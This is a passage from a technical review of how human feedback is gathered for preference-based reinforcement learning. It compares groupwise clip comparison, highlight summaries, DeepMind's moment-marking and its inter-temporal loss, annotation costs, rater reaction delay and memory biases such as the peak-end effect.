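A total used as a tiebreaker mostly affects close comparisons, where a wrong number does the least harm. But it can make an experiment's results look better than they should. The totals appear to come from the task's true reward, which the learning program isn't supposed to have access to. When an undecided volunteer follows the total, some information about that reward gets into the training data. Agents trained with the new method learned faster than those trained with PEBBLE, but the success rates of both may be higher than they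 would be in a project with no true reward to display.

### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show raters many clips at once but deliberately hide the predicted rewards, so that these don't influence the answers. Their interface has two linked views:

- The exploration view is a circular chart of all the recorded behaviours. Each segment of the inner ring is one behaviour, and the outer rings combine similar behaviours into larger and larger groups. Coloured lines connect behaviours that the rater has already compared, and grey lines suggest new comparisons.
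- The comparison view plays the videos of two groups that the rater has selected in the chart. The rater can remove a clip or move it to the other group, then says which group comes closer to the desired behaviour.

To build the chart, a program stretches or compresses recordings in time, so that a slow step matches a fast one, and measures how similar each pair is. It then repeatedly merges the most similar groups of recordings. The suggestions favour pairs of groups where the fitted reward functions disagree about comparisons between the groups but agree about comparisons within each.

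A choice between groups of $m$ and $n$ clips could give $m \times n$ labels, one for each pair. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this and found that agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so they use only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, with every clip appearing at least once. For example, a choice between groups of five and three clips gives five labels instead of fifteen.

Some of these labels will be wrong even if the rater judges the groups correctly. Suppose the true scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. A clip from the worse group then beats one from the better group in about 8 percent of pairs if the group averages are two standard deviations apart, and in 24 percent if they are one standard deviation apart. The method therefore depends on groups whose members are very similar.

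In simulations on six tasks, three kinds of simulated rater each made 400 comparisons. One compared pairs of clips, one compared the groups that the program suggested, and the third chose groups for itself. These are the average final rewards for three of the tasks, over five runs:

| Task | Pairs | Suggested groups | Self-chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
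| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |

Across all six tasks, normalised rewards were 69 percent higher with self-chosen groups than with pairs, but the rater that chose its own groups gave about 690 labels per run instead of 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same number of labels for every method, the advantage of self-chosen groups over pairs was no longer clearly significant ($p = 0.08$), and suggested groups did worse than pairs. The benefit of comparing groups therefore seems to come from getting more labels and from choosing good comparisons.

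The simulated rater also had an unrealistic advantage because it selected groups using the true average rewards, so that its comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour. A person has to find that range by exploring the chart.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then trained Hopper with both interfaces, in counterbalanced order. They had seven three-minute rounds with each interface.

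| Result after 21 minutes of feedback | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface led to a better agent for seven of the ten people, but the difference in final reward wasn't statistically significant. The 86.7 percent refers to labels, not decisions, since one decision about two groups supplies several labels. Labels from the same decision share its mistakes, so they are worth less than the same number of separate answers.

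Labelling speed may also vary widely between tasks. In three demonstrations with the group interface, the researchers collected about 15, 17 and 30 labels a minute. Christiano and colleagues collected 900 comparisons for the Hopper backflip in less than an hour, which is at least 15 a minute. Only the fastest demonstration, which taught Hopper a double backflip, was clearly faster than that, and the comparison is rough because the target behaviours differed.

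Most of the ten participants found the group interface more efficient and useful than pairwise comparison, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best agent did so with the group interface, but called pairwise comparison quick and "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend keeping each round below 200 behaviours.

Groups don't make it any easier to remember the beginning of a clip, and the study didn't test memory. Lapses may still matter less with groups, because if six similar clips all show the same limp, a rater who misses it in one will probably see it in another. But one spectacular fall could make the rater judge the whole group more harshly, unless the rater notices that the clip doesn't belong and removes it.

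### Summaries made of selected moments

A long recording also contains a lot that isn't worth watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and warn that people may stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their program instead picks out the moments when the agent's decision matters most. It measures the importance of a state $s$ as

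$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Importance is low if every action leads to about the same result, and high if a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward. For example, missing a motorway exit matters more than missing a turn in a city where the next street is just as good.

The program ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments, at least 50 steps apart. Each 40-step clip ended ten steps after the important moment, to show what led up to the decision and what followed. People watched summaries of different agents and chose an agent to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching these summaries than after random clips or the first clips of the recording. A second version, which avoided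 showing several similar moments, helped them further.

Researchers still use the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as an example of summarising an agent's behaviour, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of text summaries. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares summaries made from clips of other kinds of moments, each about five seconds long. The researchers removed the points and remaining lives from the picture to avoid biasing viewers, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues did.

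No published study seems to have tested such summaries in preference labelling. Choosing the better agent is a related task, but people labelling preferences usually compare two particular clips, while a summary collects moments from many games.

Separate summaries can also make two agents look more alike than they are. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two agents may rate the same situations as important and act identically in them, but differently everywhere else. Their program runs two agents together until they choose different actions, then records what each does next and shows both recordings at once. People identified the better agent more successfully with these paired recordings than with separate highlights.

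This format would suit preference labelling quite well, because both clips begin in the same state and neither agent gets credit for a better start. But the program ranks disagreements by the difference in value between the final states, so it selects pairs with very different endings, which is a drawback if raters already give endings too much weight.

Highlight summaries of high-stakes moments similarly give peaks extra weight, because the rater can't consider the moments left out. The selection causes this bias, so neither a perfect memory nor replaying the summary can correct it.

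Suppose two robots each walk for 1,000 steps. Robot A walks well, earning 0.8 per step, except for a 40-step stumble at 0.1 per step. Robot B shuffles at 0.3 per step, except for a neat 40-step recovery at 0.9 per step.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the whole episode | 772 | 324 |
| Total for the 40 steps in the summary | 4 | 36 |

If the summary shows only the stumble and the recovery, an ideal rater chooses B, even though A earned more than twice as much. A random 40-step clip of A would have only about an 8 percent chance of including any part of the stumble.

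A state can be important because the stakes are high, even if no extreme reward follows, as when an agent smoothly avoids a collision. Amir and Amir also intend their summaries to include both failures and successes, unlike the videos that sports scouts use. But falls, collisions and narrow escapes tend to be both important and memorable, so in many tasks the selected moments will largely be the ones that already dominate memory.

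Preference-based learning adds a further difficulty, because the agent's expected rewards come from the reward function that the raters are supposed to correct. If that function wrongly treats wasting energy as harmless, the program will rate moments when the robot wastes energy as unimportant and probably leave them out of the summary, so the raters won't be able to object to them.

A designer could reduce these problems by mixing highlights with moments sampled evenly from the episode, and by telling raters how much of the episode each kind of moment represents. The program should also apply each answer only to the steps the rater saw. Otherwise, a vote against robot A's stumble also lowers the reward for 960 steps of good walking.

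## Marking moments within an episode

When raters mark moments within an episode, they don't have to judge the whole episode at once, and it becomes easier to tell which actions helped or hurt. A rater who marks a stumble when they see it doesn't have to remember it until the end or weigh it against everything else, because a program adds up the marks.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a graph with the mouse to give every time step a value. They also mention having people divide an episode into good and bad parts. On the platform built by Yuan and colleagues, raters can mark the few time steps that matter in a long task, such as when the agent picks up a key and unlocks a door. The program learns to recognise such moments and uses them to guide the agent.

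### DeepMind's interactive agents

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) collected marks on a very large scale. The agents acted in the Playhouse, a set of simulated rooms with furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and the other, the solver, responded. The team first trained agents to imitate human solvers, then recorded people giving these agents instructions in five-minute episodes.

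Whole episodes were hard to compare because each had its own rooms, conversation and tasks. A rater can't easily say whether an agent that fetched a duck did better than one that counted chairs. The team considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting point, but long interactions diverge even then, and resetting a real robot's surroundings is often difficult. So the raters compared moments within a single episode.

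The raters watched each recording from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and could scan backwards and forwards by moving the mouse. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom was positive, while picking up a different object or knocking things over was negative.

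Raters placed about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, most of which had only one rater. To place a mark, a rater had to remember the current instruction and roughly how far the agent had got, but not how well it had done three minutes earlier.

### How marks become rewards

The DeepMind team treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment. A neural network assigns every moment a utility, $U(x_t)$, which represents how well the episode is going at time $t$, given everything so far. The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model then applies the usual logistic formula to two moments from one episode rather than to two clips.

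For each pair of times $t_1 < t_2$, with utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$, the loss depends on the marks between them:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive} \\ -\log \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative} \\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $C$ sets how strongly unmarked stretches count. Positive marks raise the later utility, negative marks lower it, and a stretch without marks brings the two utilities closer together. The program ignores pairs of moments that have both kinds of mark between them.

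The reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to $U(x_T) - U(x_0)$, the last utility minus the first. The agent therefore still has a total to maximise, although no rater had to estimate one.

Suppose an agent picks up the duck at 10 seconds, which gets a positive mark, and drops it at 20 seconds, which gets a negative one. The network currently assigns utilities of 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.7 to the moments at 5, 15, 25 and 30 seconds.

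| Moments compared | Marks in between | Change in utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 seconds | Positive | +1.5 | 0.20 |
| 15 and 25 seconds | Negative | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| 15 and 30 seconds | Negative | −0.8 | 0.37 |
| 25 and 30 seconds | None | +0.2 | 0.04 × $C$ |
| 5 and 25, 5 and 30 seconds | Both | +0.5, +0.7 | Ignored |

Training will raise the utility at 15 seconds relative to the other three moments and bring the utilities of the last two closer together. But the program ignores every pair that spans both marks, so the network can only learn from other episodes whether the agent is better off after dropping the duck than it was at the start. It could be better off if the duck landed next to the shelf, or worse off if the duck rolled under a bed.

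The team also trained a network to predict the marks directly and used its predictions as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than agents that only imitated people, but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility.

To train the final agent, the software replayed a human setter's recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. The agent learned to increase the utility while continuing to imitate people. In a live test, it succeeded in 89 percent of interactions, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone. Its success rate was 92 or 93 percent of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. The team also ran two rounds of recording, marking and retraining on building towers, with 55,000 episodes in the first round and another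 66,000 in the second. The resulting agent scored better than people on the tower test.

These results show that marks on five-minute episodes can train a capable agent. The team didn't train an agent on votes about clips or whole episodes, so the results don't show whether marks work better.

The team also notes that raters may mostly mark what is easy to judge locally, and that the loss weights every mark equally. This could make an agent short-sighted. It might avoid an action that raters often mark as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. Putting the duck down to move a chair out of the way could be one example.

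### A single marker for success or failure

The DeepMind team used a simpler mark to test agents. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the software replays the beginning of a recorded human interaction, then hands control to the agent and records what it does. A rater watches the recording and places one marker at the first success or failure.

The rule keeps later events from affecting the judgement. An agent that puts a ball in a box and then knocks the box over still counts as having succeeded. But the marker doesn't record how well the agent did the task or what it broke afterwards.

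This test took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation, in which people spent about 180 hours with each agent, playing about 2,200 five-minute episodes. The marker doesn't explain all of this reduction, because raters could also skip through recordings and didn't have to think of instructions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true successes and on true failures, was close to 90 percent. The test also ranked agents much as live evaluation did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.64 for automatic tests and 0.46 for a measure of how well agents predicted human actions.

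To find out why people's own attempts at the tasks sometimes failed, the team reviewed 100 attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59 cases the player was at fault. The other 41 came from the rating:

- Raters marked 11 successes as failures by mistake.
- In 15 cases they were too strict, for instance about how neatly objects stood in a row.
- In 15 cases it was unclear whether the player's response was right.

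Raters marked about 27 percent of human attempts as failures, so these 41 percent amount to about 11 percent of all attempts, which fits the accuracy figure. The team's categories don't include forgetting, though a lapse of memory could look like a simple mistake. Raters seem to have struggled mainly with deciding what counts as success, and marking moments doesn't make that easier.

### The cost in time and the reaction delay

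Collecting marks takes longer than just watching the recordings. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators label 100 recordings of robot tasks in four ways. Reviewers then checked whether the labels followed the instructions.

| What people marked | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| The ends of subtasks | 1.1 | 96% |
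| Stretches of poor execution | 1.4 | 90% |
| Subtasks and poor execution | 1.5 | 90% |

People were much faster at marking events than at giving progress scores. Marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, so a five-minute episode takes seven and a half minutes. If each episode gets 14 marks, as in the DeepMind project, a rater produces about 110 marks an hour. The earlier estimate for comparing ten-second clips side by side was 300 comparisons an hour, so marking is worthwhile only if knowing where something happened makes up for having fewer answers.

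The combination of subtasks and poor execution also resolves the uncertainty about the dropped duck. If a task has $K$ subtasks, the agent has finished $k$ of them and it has completed a share $p$ of the next, its progress is

$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

When a robot building a model aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, $p$, the completed fraction of the current subtask, returns to zero and progress falls to 6/9, so the robot keeps credit for the finished subtasks. This method only works for tasks that people can divide into ordered steps, and it counts every step equally, however hard. Cao, Zheng and colleagues retrained an existing reward model on these labels, and its estimates followed progress more consistently than with its original training targets.

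Raters who mark while a video plays also react late. Moon and colleagues put the usual delay in rating emotions at one to three seconds, and occasionally six. Suppose nothing else happens for 20 seconds before and after an event. If the mark comes two seconds late, about 10 percent of the pairs of moments in that stretch get the wrong label in the inter-temporal loss. If it comes six seconds late, about a quarter do. Most pairs stay correct because one moment lies well before the event and the other well after it. A sketched reward lacks this protection because the delay shifts the whole curve.

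Scanning back to place the mark removes most of the delay but takes time. Rating during playback may also divide people's attention. *Comparing emotional states induced by 360° videos via head-mounted display and computer screen* (2020) suggests this as a possible reason why live ratings of arousal sometimes differed from later ones.

### Letting a program choose the moments

PREFAB, the method by Moon and colleagues that uses the peak-end rule to choose what people annotate, is meant to save them time. People rate how excited they felt while playing a video game, using a recording of their own play. The procedure has four steps:

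1. A program predicts how the player's excitement rose and fell, using the game's log, the screen images and facts about the player.
2. It finds the peaks and troughs in this curve and cuts a clip of at least five seconds around each.
3. The player rates only these clips.
4. The program fills in the gaps with straight lines that continue the slope at the end of each clip.

People needed context even to rate how excited they had been a short time earlier. Twenty-five people tried PREFAB and full annotation on a two-minute shooting game. They disliked rating the short clips without preparation, and 12 named this version the worst. When they could first watch a preview of each clip, PREFAB reduced their mental and physical effort, and 16 called this version the best.

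The previews used up the time PREFAB was meant to save. The clips covered about 68 percent of a session, so watching each one twice took up to 136 percent of the session's length. PREFAB with previews was faster than full annotation in only 3 of 50 sessions, those where the clips covered less than half of the session.

To test how much information the straight lines lose, Moon and colleagues also took complete ratings, kept only the parts around peaks and troughs, and filled in the rest with straight lines. The result agreed moderately with the original ratings (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). This test took the peaks and troughs from the ratings themselves, but in practice PREFAB has to predict them, and the overlap score between its predicted regions and the true ones stayed below 0.7 out of 1.

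PREFAB makes more sense for studying emotions than for reward learning. The peak-end rule describes what people remember, which may be what someone studying players' impressions wants. Training a robot also requires information about the steady stretches between peaks, which PREFAB fills in by linear interpolation.

Other recent projects use programs to suggest marks. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), models propose when an action starts, ends or fails, and people check these proposals against the video. People spend less time searching this way, but they may not look for events that the model missed. *Event2Reward* (2026) guards against that by having people annotate each recording without seeing the machine's annotations. Reviewers then decide the final labels. This takes more work but can show what the annotators or the machine overlooked.

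### Corrections as marks

A person who takes over from a robot also marks a moment, without filling in a form. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. Each correction shows when the person stepped in and what they did instead. Wang and Fitzgerald turned the corrections into comparisons and fitted a value to each moment.

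Wang and Fitzgerald tested two ideas about the time before a correction. In the first, the person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they step in. In the second, inspired by the peak-end rule, the person thinks it improves to a peak and then gets worse, and the program had to estimate when the peak occurred. The researchers checked how well the fitted values identified the person's goal and predicted the time left before the correction.

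| Pattern before the correction | Error in identifying the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

Steady decline did better on both tests, though the margins of error overlap slightly on the test of identifying the goal. This is weak evidence against a peak effect in memory, because people were reacting to the robot as it acted instead of recalling a finished episode. The result suggests that a correction often follows a gradual decline, so a program shouldn't attribute the correction to only the last step before it.

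Wang and Fitzgerald used the same data to test learning from whole movements against learning from moments within them. The program compared the person's corrected movement with the robot's planned one, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. The error in identifying the goal was 0.70 with whole movements and 0.07 with matched points, but whole movements did slightly better at predicting when people would step in. People gave the same corrections in both cases, so the difference comes from how the program used them.

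Comparing neighbouring moments before a correction also worked better than comparing all pairs. The DeepMind loss compares distant moments too, so it would be worth testing whether it improves when limited to nearby ones. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a robot on their fitted values, so it is unclear how much these differences would affect its behaviour.

### Reasons attached to a vote

Raters can also explain a choice without marking a moment. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of clips of a vehicle driving around obstacles. They chose a clip and ticked reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

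The researchers compared this with a simple penalty that discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. The two columns for each measure show results with the learned reward weighted at 0.1 and 0.2 alongside the ordinary task reward.

| Reward trained on | Success, 0.1 | Success, 0.2 | Blind preference, 0.1 | Blind preference, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
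| Votes and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Votes and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Votes, reasons and penalty | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped compared with votes alone, but the penalty helped at least as much and required nothing from the raters. Adding reasons to the penalty made little difference in the blind judgements, which came from only three people.

Reasons also don't help much when raters forget parts of a clip, because they explain why the clip was better without marking when. The network predicts them from an average over the whole clip, so it can't identify which moment was smooth. A rater who remembers mainly the last few seconds will also probably choose reasons that fit those seconds.

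### Whether marks are free of memory bias

Raters who mark moments don't have to remember a total, but they still choose what to mark. Suppose a robot makes ten small improvements worth 1 point each and one obvious mistake that loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If the rater marks only the mistake, the DeepMind loss lowers the utility at that moment and treats the rest of the episode as unchanged, so the learned total is negative. The most striking moment dominates the judgement, as in the peak-end experiments, even though the rater forgot nothing.

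Missed events do harm because unmarked stretches still count as feedback. The DeepMind loss treats them as evidence that nothing changed, and *Grana* treats them as normal execution. *FLORA* (2026), which describes a similar protocol for two-armed robots, also treats every frame as normal until an annotator labels it otherwise. *FLORA* requires a written description of each flaw or failure but not of normal actions, so a tired annotator has a small incentive to let minor flaws pass.

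Duration neglect can also return, because a single mark for a limp looks the same whether the limp lasts four seconds or four minutes. *FLORA* and *Grana* avoid this by recording when each problem starts and ends. If people are instead asked for a judgement at fixed times, as *RoboWorM* does every three seconds, they don't have to choose what to mark, but a five-minute episode would need 100 judgements instead of about 14.

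Raters' standards can also change during an episode. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined live feedback from 50 people on three games. It matched similar-looking stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart and found that they often received very different scores. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the same move can be good early in a game and useless later. Reaction delay could account for others, but live feedback is still evidently not a stable measure of each moment.

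The available comparisons between momentary and overall ratings mostly concern feelings and impressions. In *CORAE* (2023), people watched a recording of their own conversation and continuously rated how the other person came across. A summary of these ratings, close to their average, correlated 0.72 with a single overall rating, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The study had only 24 rating curves, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.87.

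*Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (2024) found larger differences. For three of four kinds of virtual-reality video, people's continuous ratings of how pleasant they felt differed significantly from the overall ratings they gave afterwards. The overall ratings were more spread out than the averaged continuous ratings, which stayed closer to the middle. The researchers consider this consistent with the peak-end rule, but averaging also pulls ratings towards the middle, and the two methods used different scales.

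These studies suggest that momentary and overall ratings measure related but different things. They can't show which is closer to what a robot should learn. Hands and Avons found that the recency effect disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously, which is more encouraging because those viewers were judging quality instead of their own feelings.

No published study seems to have asked the same people both to mark moments in an agent's episodes and to compare whole episodes. *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness ratings* (2026) uses a design that would suit such a study. Its listeners rate each 30-second recording continuously as it plays and again as a whole afterwards, so the researchers can check which part or summary of the continuous ratings is closest to the overall rating.

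Half the raters should mark moments in clips of agents before comparing the clips, and the other half should compare first, since marking may change how people remember a clip. Some clips would contain an early stumble and others a late one. If raters penalise late stumbles more when comparing, but mark early and late stumbles equally often, marking has removed the recency effect. The stumbles should also vary in size. If raters mark nearly all the large ones but few of the small ones, the peak effect remains, and a robot trained on the marks could keep making small mistakes indefinitely.
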